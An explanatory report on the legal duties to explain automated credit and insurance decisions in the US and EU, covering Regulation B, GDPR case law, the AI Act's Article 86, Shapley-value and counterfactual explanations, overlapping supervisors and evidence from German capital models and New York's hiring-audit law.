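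In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms. The law firm Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents* summarises it as saying that lenders that use artificial intelligence still have to meet the notice requirements. A 2023 circular covered the proper use of the sample forms, which offer a checklist of common reasons. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

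Withdrawing the circulars did not remove the duty they interpreted, which comes from Regulation B. The regulation's commentary still requires accurate, specific reasons, with no exception for models that are hard to explain. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court, and the CFPB's notice, quoted in Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". But lenders' customers have lost a plain official statement that a model's complexity is no excuse for vague reasons, and a sign that the federal regulator would act against lenders who gave them.

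### What European applicants can ask for

The leading European case began with a phone contract worth 10 euros a month. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, assessed her creditworthiness automatically. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an academic blog post, her credit score was good. An Austrian court held that the agency had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. When she tried to enforce that ruling, another court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the agency had to do.

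The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it, and the blog post adds that a detailed account of every step would fail for the same reason. The court said it "could" be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, so a firm may choose another method if it is as easy to understand.

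The court also limited the usual objection that scoring methods are trade secrets. A firm that wants to withhold information on that ground must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the applicant's. National law cannot automatically exclude the applicant's right to this information when a trade secret is at stake. The SCHUFA judgment treats a credit score as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so these duties apply to credit agencies as well as lenders.

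For consumer loans, Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive, *Obligation to assess the creditworthiness of the consumer* (European Parliament and Council, 2023), is more specific. It lets the applicant ask for a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment whenever it involved automated processing, and the bank must inform her of that right. But the refusal need only state that the bank has turned her down and, where it applies, that the assessment was automated and how she can contest it. The bank must also refer her to debt advice where relevant. A European applicant therefore has to know that an explanation is worth asking for, whereas an American applicant is sent reasons, or an offer of reasons, by post.

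The Consumer Credit Directive's start date was in November, according to Digital Policy Alert's tracker of digital laws (*Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures*). But a directive does not by itself bind a private bank, so an applicant's rights depend on the law her country has passed to implement it.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that are based on a high-risk system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The person must consider that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, but her right does not depend on whether the firm agrees. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right exists only where other EU law does not already provide it.

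It is not settled when Article 86 starts to apply. The July amendment delayed three sections of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027. Those sections define high-risk systems and set the main duties. The rest of the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not delay, so an applicant could argue that she already has the right to an explanation. A bank could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the definition applies. The bank's argument seems slightly stronger, but answering a request costs it less than a dispute.

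The AI Act also leaves a gap when a lender buys scores from a credit agency. The Commission's draft guidelines treat the agency as the deployer, but Article 86 covers decisions "taken by the deployer", and the lender takes the loan decision. Read literally, the Act would not require either firm to give the applicant an explanation. She would need to rely on the GDPR, under which the agency's score can itself count as the decision.

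### Points lost on a scorecard

All these rules assume that a firm can work out why its model refused someone. This is not straightforward even with a scorecard, in which each factor earns points and the total decides the outcome. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for card use and 15 for credit history. The bank finds her weakest factor by subtracting her points for each factor from a reference value for that factor, so the result depends on which reference values it picks.

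| Reference | Card use: reference, points lost | Credit history: reference, points lost | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who just passed | 50, lost 30 | 35, lost 20 | Card use |
| All applicants | 38, lost 18 | 37, lost 22 | Credit history |
| Maximum points | 60, lost 40 | 70, lost 55 | Credit history |

The CFPB's commentary accepts both of the first two methods. Two banks with the same scorecard and the same applicant could therefore send notices with different first reasons, and both would comply. The difference matters to the applicant because she might pay down a credit card in a few months, but she can only wait for her credit history to lengthen. If the notice lists both factors, only their order changes. When a model has fifty factors and the notice lists four, the choice of reference also determines which reasons she sees.

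The commentary does not mention measuring from the maximum, but it allows other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of one of the two it names. For this applicant, measuring from the maximum gives the same first reason as measuring from the average of all applicants. The bank would have to show such agreement across its refusals, though, and it probably couldn't. Measuring from the maximum makes credit history the first reason for nearly everyone because it carries the most points. Even a typical applicant who just passed loses 35 points on credit history and only 10 on card use.

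### Shapley values

A gradient-boosted model has no points to subtract, since the effect of one factor depends on the others. Many lenders use Shapley values instead, a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Here the "winnings" are the difference between the applicant's prediction and a reference prediction. For each input i out of n:

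φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the model's prediction when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. The method adds the applicant's facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each fact changes the prediction.

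Suppose a model predicts these default risks, and the applicant has heavy debts and one missed payment:

| | No missed payment | One missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Light debts | 4% | 5% |
| Heavy debts | 8% | 17% |

The analyst compares the applicant, whose predicted risk is 17%, with someone who has no missed payment or heavy debts, whose predicted risk is 4%. The missed payment adds 1 percentage point if the analyst adds it before the debts and 9 if she adds it after them, an average of 5. The debts add 4 points if she adds them first and 12 if she adds them second, an average of 8. The two averages sum to 13, the gap between 4% and 17%. Debt has the larger average, so it is the first reason given to the applicant.

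The choice of reference can also change the first reason, even when the model and the applicant stay the same. If the bank is selling debt-consolidation loans, its typical applicant already has heavy debts. Compared with that person, at 8%, the missed payment accounts for all 9 points of the difference and the debts for none.

On a scorecard, points add up, so the order of adding facts makes no difference, and a factor's Shapley value equals the points lost against the reference. Using all applicants as the reference reproduces the CFPB's second method, and using those who barely passed reproduces the first. A bank with a boosted model can therefore defend Shapley values as the closest equivalent of a method the agency accepts, if it uses one of those two references. It would still be arguing by analogy, because the commentary was written for systems that score each factor separately.

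The calculation also needs a rule for inputs that are "absent" from a set. Software usually fills them in from other applicants' records. If it draws each value independently, it can create impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of credit history, and the model's predictions for them mean little. If it draws only from people who resemble the applicant, an input that the model ignores can still receive a share because it is correlated with one that the model uses. The second approach is risky for an American lender, since Regulation B requires the stated reasons for a refusal to relate only to factors that the system actually scored.

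The way developers divide data into inputs can also affect which reasons appear in a refusal letter. If ten inputs describe payment history and each has a Shapley value of 2 points, payment history accounts for 20 points of extra risk. But if the inputs are ranked individually, a single card-use input worth 5 points would still rank first. The bank should add up related inputs before ranking them, and fix the groups before it sees any applicant's results, so that it can't choose the grouping that produces the least embarrassing letter.

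### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is the smallest change to an applicant's data that would reverse the decision. The toy formula from the start gives a default risk of 17% to someone with one missed payment, 40% of income going to debt and four years in the same job. To get under the 10% cut-off, her total z has to fall from −1.6 to about −2.2. Any one of three changes would achieve that:

- no missed payment in the past year, which gives a risk of 8%
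- debt payments of about 10% of income instead of 40%
- about sixteen years in the job instead of four

The formula doesn't determine which change is smallest, because missed payments, percentages and years have no common unit. The bank has to decide, and the sensible test is what the applicant could do. She can't undo a missed payment, but it stops counting after a year. Cutting her debts by three-quarters might take much longer, and advice to wait twelve years is useless.

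A counterfactual is easier to check than a Shapley value. The bank can enter the changed figures into the live model and see whether it approves the loan. A Shapley ranking has no such test because it depends on the chosen reference. But a correct counterfactual can still mislead the applicant. Tree models work with thresholds, so the smallest change that leads to approval might be a fall in debt payments from 30.1% of income to 29.9%, which is accurate about the model but poor financial advice. If the bank retrains the model before she reapplies, she may get another refusal even after making the suggested change.

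Some lenders fit a simple model to imitate the complex one and take the reasons for a refusal from the simple model. Suppose the simple model also refuses 95% of the people the complex model refuses. If the bank refuses 2,000 people a year, 100 of them receive reasons from a model that would have approved them. Those reasons can hardly "accurately describe" the factors the bank scored, as the American commentary requires. Validators should count these cases, which they can do in an afternoon.

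A bank could measure whether a better explanation helps people. It could randomly assign 2,000 refused applicants to two equal groups, sending one the usual list of factors and the other a letter with a realistic target. If 45 people in the first group and 90 in the second get a loan from the bank within eighteen months, the gap is about four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The bank should count everyone in both groups, because comparing only those who reapply would miss people the letter discouraged from reapplying. It should also compare defaults, because some people may have met the target by moving a debt somewhere the credit bureau can't see it.

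### Explaining a price

People who get credit or insurance at a bad price usually learn less than people who are refused. In the US, Regulation B doesn't treat it as an adverse action when an applicant accepts a counteroffer at a higher rate, so the lender doesn't have to give her reasons. If her credit report led to materially worse terms, she gets a risk-based pricing notice instead. That notice includes her credit score if the lender used one, according to the compliance site RegAlert. It doesn't have to state how much more she is paying.

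American insurers must also send a notice when a credit report leads them to charge an applicant more. In a 2007 case involving the insurer Safeco, the Supreme Court measured the increase against what the applicant would have paid if the insurer had ignored the report. If that baseline is $1,000, people with excellent credit pay $800, and an applicant pays $950, she gets no notice, even though her credit history makes her premium $150 higher than theirs.

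The sister company might not have to send the federal notice about its lifestyle score, which raised some life premiums by 20%, if the score's vendor doesn't count as a consumer reporting agency. Colorado's AI law wouldn't require a notice either, because it treats insurers covered by the state's insurance-algorithm statute as compliant. Other insurers in Colorado must give customers the thirty-day disclosure. A borrower offered a materially worse price gets that disclosure only if the price is likely to limit her access to credit.

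Article 13 of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, *Personalised offers on the basis of automated processing* (European Parliament and Council, 2023), requires lenders to tell consumers when an offer was personalised by automated processing of their data. A customer offered 5,000 euros for a year at 12% instead of 9% would learn that software personalised the offer, but not that it cost her an extra 150 euros or why. If a separate tool set the rate, Article 86 of the AI Act wouldn't help her, because the Commission's draft guidelines place such tools outside the high-risk list.

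Article 86 is more useful in life and health insurance than in credit, because the Consumer Credit Directive does not apply to insurance. If an underwriter used real judgment along with a model's risk estimate to set a life insurance premium, the applicant may fall outside the GDPR right too, and Article 86 could then be their only EU right to an explanation. A motor insurance customer in the same position has no right to an explanation unless national law provides one.

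### One letter for several rules

These overlapping duties create little extra work. In Colorado, one letter can satisfy both federal and state law. The federal thirty days run from the complete application and Colorado's run from the decision, which comes later, so a letter that meets the federal deadline is never late for Colorado.

The federal and state notices also contain mostly different information. The federal notice gives the bank's reasons for refusing. Under the Colorado General Assembly's act, the state disclosure explains what part the technology played. On request, it also covers the system's name and version, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data. A refused applicant who learns that the bank took her income from a data broker knows where to look for an error. She can ask the bank to correct the income but not the score, because the act exempts predictions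 and scores from the right to correction. The bank can withhold trade secrets if it tells her it has done so. Unlike EU law, the act doesn't require the bank to show them to an authority first.

Commentators in Europe disagree about whether Article 86 matters. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that it adds little after SCHUFA, because the GDPR right also covers some decisions in which people take part. This argument is largely right for ordinary consumer loans, where the new directive also applies, but less convincing for mortgages, large loans and life insurance when a person makes the decision. *The Right to Explanation of a Credit Score*, an article in a privacy law journal, treats the three European laws together, and a bank should do the same, because it makes no sense to ask a refused applicant which law she is relying on.

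One explanation could serve all of them. For the applicant in the toy example, the bank might write:

> Our scoring model estimated a 17% chance that you would not repay, and we lend only below 10%. The main reason was that your credit bureau record shows a missed payment in the past year. Without that missed payment, the estimate would have been 8% and we would have offered you the loan. Your debt payments, at 40% of your income, also counted against you. If any of this is wrong, you can tell us, and a loan officer will look at your application again.

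The letter states what data the bank used and how, what role the model played, and what change would have reversed the decision. A bank that worries people will game a printed cut-off could leave out the percentages and keep the rest. The trade-secret argument for withholding the reasons themselves is weak, because a competitor learns little from the fact that missed payments count.

The legal minimum is much lower. A US lender could satisfy Regulation B with "Credit history; debt burden". A European bank could answer that its model estimates risk from income, debts and payment record, which is true for every applicant and explains nothing about the individual case. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment should rule that out, since it requires the firm to describe what it "actually applied", as quoted by the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen. But an applicant who gets a vague reply has to complain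 to an authority or go to court, and few will do that over a small loan.

In its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks for official guidelines and warns that Article 86 could otherwise become "a purely formal obligation". It wants deployers to explain decisions automatically, and to give reasons quickly when they refuse to explain one. Automatic explanations would bring Europe closer to American practice of the past half century, and they deserve support because otherwise the right will mostly help people who already know about it.

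BEUC asks too much of explanations when it also expects them to help consumers discover biased data or poor validation. The applicant from group B has a true default risk of 7%, but the model scored her at 10.9%. The bank can accurately tell her which facts raised her score and how much lower her debts would have to be to change the decision. That explanation would not show her that the model overstates the risk of people like her, because finding the error requires comparing predictions with defaults across a thousand loans.

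## Dealing with several supervisors

In the EU, several authorities could compare the loan model's decisions across many applicants, each for its own purpose.

### Who checks the loan model in the EU

The ECB directly supervises euro-area banks with more than 30 billion euros in assets. If the example bank has its head office in the euro area, the ECB checks whether the bank's models threaten its soundness. National supervisors do this for most smaller banks.

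The AI Act has its own enforcer, the market surveillance authority. In the marked-up text from Osborne Clarke, Article 74 gives this role to the national authority that already supervises the firm's finances, if the AI system is directly connected with a financial service. A country may choose another authority if it ensures coordination. The July amendment gave the Commission's AI Office sole power over some systems built on general-purpose models, but it left financial institutions' systems with national authorities.

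The data-protection authority enforces the GDPR, including its rules on automated decisions. Another authority, which in some countries is the financial supervisor, enforces the national law that implements the Consumer Credit Directive. Under Article 77, equality bodies, which deal with discrimination, can obtain the AI Act documents they need from the market surveillance authority and, if those are not enough, ask it to organise a test of the system.

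### Germany, Sweden and Luxembourg

Member states had to publish contact details for their AI Act authorities by 2 August 2025. Germany's implementing law came into force almost a year later, on 29 July 2026. On that day the federal network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur (2026), announced that it had become the market surveillance authority, the single point of contact and the place to send complaints. Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* explains that the agency is responsible unless the law names a more specific authority.

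For finance, the more specific authority is BaFin, the German financial supervisor. It covers AI directly connected with activities that need its authorisation, so it checks the loan model. Other authorities check the same bank's recruitment tools, according to Starling Insights' *BaFin Begins Monitoring Firms’ Use of AI* (2026). The cooperative banks' association (BVR) pointed out this split in *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*, its comment on the draft law, but agreed that BaFin should supervise AI credit checks on individuals.

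BaFin will examine a sample of the AI applications that many financial institutions use, rather than every system, because it reads the Act as requiring monitoring rather than supervision, according to PYMNTS's *German Financial Regulator BaFin to Monitor Banks' AI Use* (2026). It already checks for banned practices, transparency and staff training, and will add high-risk systems in December 2027. The consultancy usd expects BaFin to align this work closely with its ongoing supervision of firms' soundness (*Bafin to Supervise AI in the Financial Sector*, 2026). Sampling widely used applications makes sense for software that many banks have bought, but a model that one bank built for itself could stay out of the sample for years.

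Sweden was still preparing its AI supervision in August 2026. *FI rustas för att granska bankernas AI* (Colliander, 2026) reports that a government inquiry proposed the telecoms regulator as lead authority, with the data-protection authority and the financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen, sharing supervision of high-risk AI. Finansinspektionen supports its part of the plan. The government proposed extra money for Finansinspektionen in the spring budget and intends to make it the market surveillance authority for finance.

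A bill before Luxembourg's parliament in January 2026 would give banks and insurers different authorities for AI. According to National Law Review's *EU and Luxembourg Update on the European Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the financial supervisor, CSSF, would cover AI in financial services and the Commissariat aux Assurances would cover insurance. CSSF already has some information about firms' use of AI from a survey it ran with the central bank in 2024. About 38% of banks had AI projects in use or development, and the projects that firms reported included pilots in credit scoring.

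The example group would therefore deal with one AI Act authority in Germany or Sweden and two in Luxembourg, although the bank and the insurer run the same bias tests.

### Orders and fines

A market surveillance authority has strong powers over the models it investigates. The provider must give it full access to the documentation and to the data used for training and testing. It can demand the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other checks have not been enough. It must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to believe that the system puts people's rights at risk. If it finds a breach, it must require the firm to correct or withdraw the system within at most fifteen working days.

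Under Article 82, an authority that finds a risk to fundamental rights must require the firm to remove that risk even if the system complies with the Act. A bank could therefore have a complete file and a valid declaration of conformity and still have to change its model.

In *German banks and insurers warned to avoid AI shortcomings*, Boguslawski and Coyle (2026) quote a BaFin official warning of fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of annual turnover in "extreme" cases. Under the Act, those maximums apply only to banned practices such as social scoring. The fine for breaching the main duties of providers or deployers is up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of 2 billion euros, the maximum is 60 million euros, or 20 million for giving an authority incorrect information.

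The Act's list of breaches with set maximum fines omits Article 27, the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights. The penalty for a lender that skips this assessment depends on national law. When setting any fine, the authority considers any fines other authorities have already imposed on the firm for the same conduct, and whether the firm reported the problem itself.

### The ECB's opinion of March 2026

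The largest banks answer to the ECB for soundness and to a national authority for the AI Act. The *Opinion of the European Central Bank* (2026) warns that this arrangement may work badly because the deemed-compliance clauses could lead firms to believe, mistakenly, that the ECB applies the Act. The ECB's mandate covers the soundness of banks, and it regards conformity assessments and the pursuit of breaches as work for market surveillance authorities.

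Information also flows mostly from market surveillance authorities to the ECB. Under Article 74, these authorities should report anything that may be relevant to the ECB's supervisory work. The ECB may share confidential findings only where EU law explicitly allows it, and it finds no sufficient basis in the Act for sharing them with market surveillance authorities. Suppose its inspectors examine the governance of the bank's models and find that nobody follows up on warnings. On the ECB's reading, they cannot give that finding to BaFin. BaFin would have to investigate again, and the bank would have to answer the same questions twice.

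The ECB also warned that supervisors could give conflicting guidance on linked models. The use test in the capital rules links the capital model to lending, but the ECB assesses the capital model and the market surveillance authority assesses the loan model, most likely at different times.

Suppose both models use an applicant's income growth over the past year. In spring the ECB reviews the capital model and accepts this input as a sound predictor. In autumn BaFin reviews the loan model and tells the bank to drop the input because it disadvantages pensioners. If the bank drops it from the loan model only, the two models diverge and the ECB may question whether the capital model still guides lending. If the bank drops it from both, it may need the ECB's permission for a material change to the capital model. The ECB acknowledged that better information exchange would not fully solve this,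 because the two sets of requirements can conflict.

It proposed three amendments to the Act:

- a statement that the Act does not affect the powers of bank supervisors
- a statement that using the Act's technical standards is voluntary and does not limit the ECB's supervision
- a legal basis for the ECB and national bank supervisors to share confidential findings with market surveillance authorities, which would also have to report to national bank supervisors

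Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published in July, adopted none of the amendments the ECB had suggested. Its preamble mentions the ECB's opinion, but the articles on reporting to the ECB and on confidentiality are unchanged. The regulation does add a paragraph 13 to Article 2, where the ECB had suggested placing its first amendment, but that paragraph concerns product-safety law. Its addition to the article on standards is also about products. The regulation strengthens cooperation, including exchange of information, between market surveillance authorities and the bodies that protect fundamental rights, but those bodies do not include supervisors responsible for the soundness of banks.

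### The gap behind deemed compliance

The missing exchange matters most for the deployer's duty to monitor a model in use, which a bank meets by following the governance rules in banking law. The ECB judges whether a large bank follows those rules, and it does so to protect the bank's soundness. BaFin enforces the Act, but for this duty the Act refers it to banking law. Officials at each authority could reasonably assume that the other is checking whether the bank monitors harm to applicants, when neither is.

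The clause can also protect a bank that no longer qualifies for it. If the ECB finds that a bank has broken the governance rules, the bank loses its claim to deemed compliance, but BaFin would not know because the ECB cannot pass on the finding. The ECB wrote that this causes "serious coordination and enforcement problems".

The gap is narrower for a bank that built its own model, like the one in the example, because it also has the provider's stricter monitoring duty. A lender that buys its model has only the deployer's duty, and its vendor, which has the provider's duty, sees only the results that the lender sends back. The lender has a record of every approval and refusal, including the applicant's age, but the Act treats its monitoring as sufficient.

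Two things limit the damage. The same national authority often supervises a smaller bank's soundness and its compliance with the AI Act, so the authority's staff can share information more easily. Deemed compliance protects a bank from a finding that it broke the monitoring duty, but an authority can still give an order under Article 82 once it learns of the problem.

### The American arrangement

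The United States has no equivalent of the market surveillance authority. The OCC examines national banks' models for soundness, and the Federal Reserve or the FDIC examines those of state-chartered banks together with state agencies. For banks with more than $10 billion in assets, the CFPB checks compliance with most federal consumer law, including the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. State insurance commissioners supervise the sister insurer's prices and its use of outside data.

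Colorado's attorney general has sole power to enforce the state's new AI law. An OCC examiner who notices that a bank has left out the Colorado notice cannot penalise the bank under that law, and neither can the refused applicant. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a state attorney general may sue a national bank to enforce state law but may not demand its records as a supervisor would. If the example bank's Colorado lender has a national charter, the attorney general would mostly depend on complaints until he was ready to sue.

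This arrangement duplicates less work than the European one because nobody applies a general AI law to the model itself. It also leaves fewer people who might look for harm to applicants.

### One fault, followed through every authority

Suppose the bank launches the new version of its loan model in January 2028, and that year wages rise by 6% and pensions by 2%. In the training data, people whose income grew more slowly than average had usually lost working hours. The model therefore assigns pensioners a higher risk of default, although their pensions are as secure as before. Wage earners' scores improve slightly.

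| | Applicants a year | Approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60 | 1,200 | 960 (80%) | 768 (64%) |
| Everyone else | 8,800 | 7,040 (80%) | 7,216 (82%) |
| All applicants | 10,000 | 8,000 (80%) | 7,984 (80%) |

The approval rate for older applicants falls to 0.78 of the rate for everyone else, but the overall approval rate hardly changes. A stability index that compares the shares of applicants above and below the cut-off stays close to zero. The bank's credit losses do not rise either, because the model's errors make it too cautious. The next table lists how each authority could learn of the fault and what it could then do.

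| Authority | How it could learn of the fault | What it could order |
|---|---|---|
| ECB | Validation reports and inspections, if they split results by age | Better controls or more capital, on grounds of soundness |
| Market surveillance authority, such as BaFin | Incident report, complaint or sample check | Correction or withdrawal of the model, and fines |
| Data-protection authority | Complaint about an automated refusal or a poor explanation | Changes to the use of personal data, or a ban on it, and fines |
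| Consumer credit authority | Complaint about the credit assessment | Depends on national law |
| Equality body | Complaint, or notice from the market surveillance authority | Nothing under the AI Act, but it can ask for a test |
| OCC or other federal examiner | Validation file | Changes, if the fault breaks federal law or threatens soundness |
| CFPB | Examination or complaint | Changes, if the bank broke federal consumer law |
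| Colorado attorney general | Complaint about a notice, correction or review | Compliance with those duties, but no change to the model under the AI law |
| State insurance commissioner | Only if an insurance model had a similar fault | Changes to insurance practices |

The bank would be the first to find out, if it checked. It gets about 300 applicants over 60 each quarter, and chance alone would move their approval rate by a couple of percentage points. A 16-point fall would therefore stand out in the first quarterly report that showed approvals by age.

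The bank's lawyers could conclude that it has no breach to report, because it is debatable whether the Consumer Credit Directive's ban on age discrimination covers the unintended effect of a neutral input. The deployer's duty to alert the authority and suspend the model has a lower threshold, since a risk to people's rights is enough to trigger it.

If the bank reports, BaFin has seven days to take appropriate measures and must inform the equality body. The bank must investigate, but before telling the authority it may not alter the model in a way that could hide the cause, so it should keep a copy before retraining. With fifteen days to report, seven for the first measures and fifteen working days for a correction, about six weeks could pass even if BaFin's evaluation took no time. In those weeks the bank would refuse about 23 older people whom it would have accepted at the January rate.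 Over a full year without a report, it would refuse 192 such people.

Complaints are a weak substitute. The bank refuses 432 applicants over 60 in a year. If 3% of them complain, the 13 complaints would be split among the bank, BaFin, the data-protection authority and the consumer authority. Each would concern a single refusal, and the stated reason, slow income growth, would be accurate. An official with three such letters would have little cause to suspect the model.

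The ECB might find the fault if its inspectors asked for results by age, but it would have little reason to act on an overcautious model. It also interprets the law as barring it from telling BaFin about the fault.

If the Colorado version has the same fault, an order is even less likely. Regulation B forbids scoring systems from counting old age against an applicant, and lenders from discounting income because it is a pension. The model uses neither age nor the source of income, so a lawyer would have to argue that penalising slow growth amounts to the same thing. Otherwise, without the effects test, the CFPB would need evidence that the bank chose the input to keep pensioners out. The attorney general would find that the bank had sent its notices on time. A claim over the approvals themselves would then have to rely on Colorado's older discrimination statutes, if they cover age.

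The bank can make up for some of this, because the secrecy rules that stop the ECB from sharing its findings still let the bank share its own figures. It could send the same quarterly table of approvals by age to both its ECB supervisors and BaFin. It could also correct the input by comparing pensioners' income growth with that of other pensioners.

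## Judging whether the added rules improve oversight

A bank that reports the same figures to two authorities does more work, but nobody knows from experience yet whether this helps anyone find faults sooner. Neither the AI Act's duties for credit and insurance models nor Colorado's law has started to apply, and no study appears to have measured the effect of either on lenders or insurers.

The closest evidence comes from rules for German banks' capital models and for hiring software in New York City. Like the AI Act, both sets of rules rely on firms to produce figures about their own models.

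### When a second check finds more

The argument for overlapping rules is that every check misses some faults, which another check may find. Suppose a bank's models develop 100 faults over several years, and the existing checks find 80. An added check that finds half of the remaining 20 leaves 10. But if the staff doing the added check work from the validators' file and find only the faults already recorded there, all 20 remain despite the added expense.

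| Situation | Found by existing checks | Found by the added check | Found only by the added check | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added check | 80 | – | – | 20 |
| Independent added check | 80 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Added check that copies the file | 80 | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| Independent added check, but validators relax | 60 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

The last row shows how an added check can fail even when it is independent. If the validators expect someone else to look again, or spend their time filling in the new forms, they may find only 60 faults instead of 80. The added check then looks effective because it finds 20 faults that nobody else found, but the total is still 80, so the bank is no safer than before.

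A board that sees only the totals can't tell a copied check from an independent one, since both report 50 faults. The overlap between the two lists helps a little. If the checks are independent, multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of all the faults. With 80 faults on one list, 50 on the other and 40 on both, the estimate is 80 × 50 / 40 = 100. The two lists together contain 90 different faults, so about 10 are still missing. With a copied check, the overlap is 50 and the same calculation gives 80, which suggests that the bank has found everything when 20 faults remain.

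Planting errors is a better test. The bank could introduce ten errors into a copy of its loan model, such as reading a blank credit record as a clean one, and record which ones the validators find and which ones the added check finds. People can only plant errors they have thought of, so the results will make both checks look better than they are. The test would still show whether the added check finds anything the validators miss.

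An independent check doesn't always require different staff or data. In the earlier example, where the model overstated group B's risk, the validators had all the loans they needed but missed the error because they compared only the totals. The AI Act requires the bank to run another check on the same records. The conformity assessment is more likely to duplicate earlier work, because it mainly compares the bank's own documents with a list of requirements.

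### German banks and approved models

Since 2007, German banks have been able to use internal capital models if their supervisor approves. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested these models' default estimates on central bank records of loans to firms up to 2012.

Banks moved their loan portfolios to the new approach one at a time, because supervisors held back approval until they trusted each model. A firm could therefore have a loan in an approved portfolio at one bank and a loan in a portfolio awaiting approval at another. Both banks had to estimate the chance that the firm would default within a year, but a lower estimate reduced required capital only at the bank with the approved portfolio.

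For the same firm in the same year, estimates in approved portfolios were 22% to 29% lower. Losses and interest rates on those loans were similar or higher. The interest rates suggest that the banks knew how risky the borrowers were. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed 34.7 billion euros more capital for the approved portfolios, an increase of 76%.

The understatement was greatest where the benefit was largest, at banks short of capital and on loans to safer firms, where a small cut in the estimate saves a lot of capital. It was also greater under the version of the approach that left more to the bank's judgement. The banks don't appear to have simply marked down old figures, because estimates for existing borrowers did not change significantly when their loans moved to the new approach, and the gap was widest on loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues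 accept that other explanations are possible but think the most natural one is that banks used their discretion to reduce their capital.

Supervisors had approved the banks' models, and the banks had to keep validating them, yet there was evidence that the models understated risk. It came from the interest rates, which the banks had set for their own commercial reasons and had no motive to distort. This is a reason to doubt that a second check will work just because an authority carries it out.

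The result applies only partly to a loan model. A lender's validators already look for understated risk, because it costs money, but they have less reason to look for overstated risk in a small group. The bank also has a motive to report a small gap between groups, and it chooses the groups and the measure. But that figure doesn't affect how much capital the bank must hold, so the motive is weaker than it was for the German banks. The study covers loans to firms, and regulators have since changed the capital rules to address some of these problems.

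The most useful lesson for supervisors is to compare what a firm reports with records it produced for another purpose. A market surveillance authority could recalculate the gap in approval rates from data in the bank's application system instead of accepting the figure in the technical file. An insurance supervisor could check an insurer's reported figures against the premiums customers actually paid.

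### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest precedent for a law that makes firms test algorithms for discrimination. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent audit every year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and race, using a ratio like the one lenders use, but the law sets no pass mark. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

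In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for these documents as a job seeker would. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it heavily enough, and the employer judges that for itself, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

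Nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8, the usual warning level. That could mean that the tools treat groups fairly, or that employers with bad results did not publish them. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or about $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. *New Research*, an account of the findings by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, quotes the researchers' suggestion that lawyers may tell companies it is safer not to comply than to publish evidence for a lawsuit.

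The audits themselves are hardly more reassuring. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. Most used records of real applicants, but 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the result had nothing to do with how the tool treats people. An employer could also rely on an audit of data pooled from several employers, even if little or none of the data was its own.

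In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. If a tool selected 40 of 100 known applicants in one group and the comparison group's selection rate was 50%, the ratio of the two rates would be 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. Suppose there were also 50 applicants whose group nobody recorded. If all of them belonged to the first group and the tool rejected them all, that group's selection rate would be 40 / 150, or about 27%, and the ratio would be 0.53. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 60% and the ratio 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits that gave the necessary figures and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They regard the assumption behind that figure as extreme. When they spread the missing applicants across groups in proportion to the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

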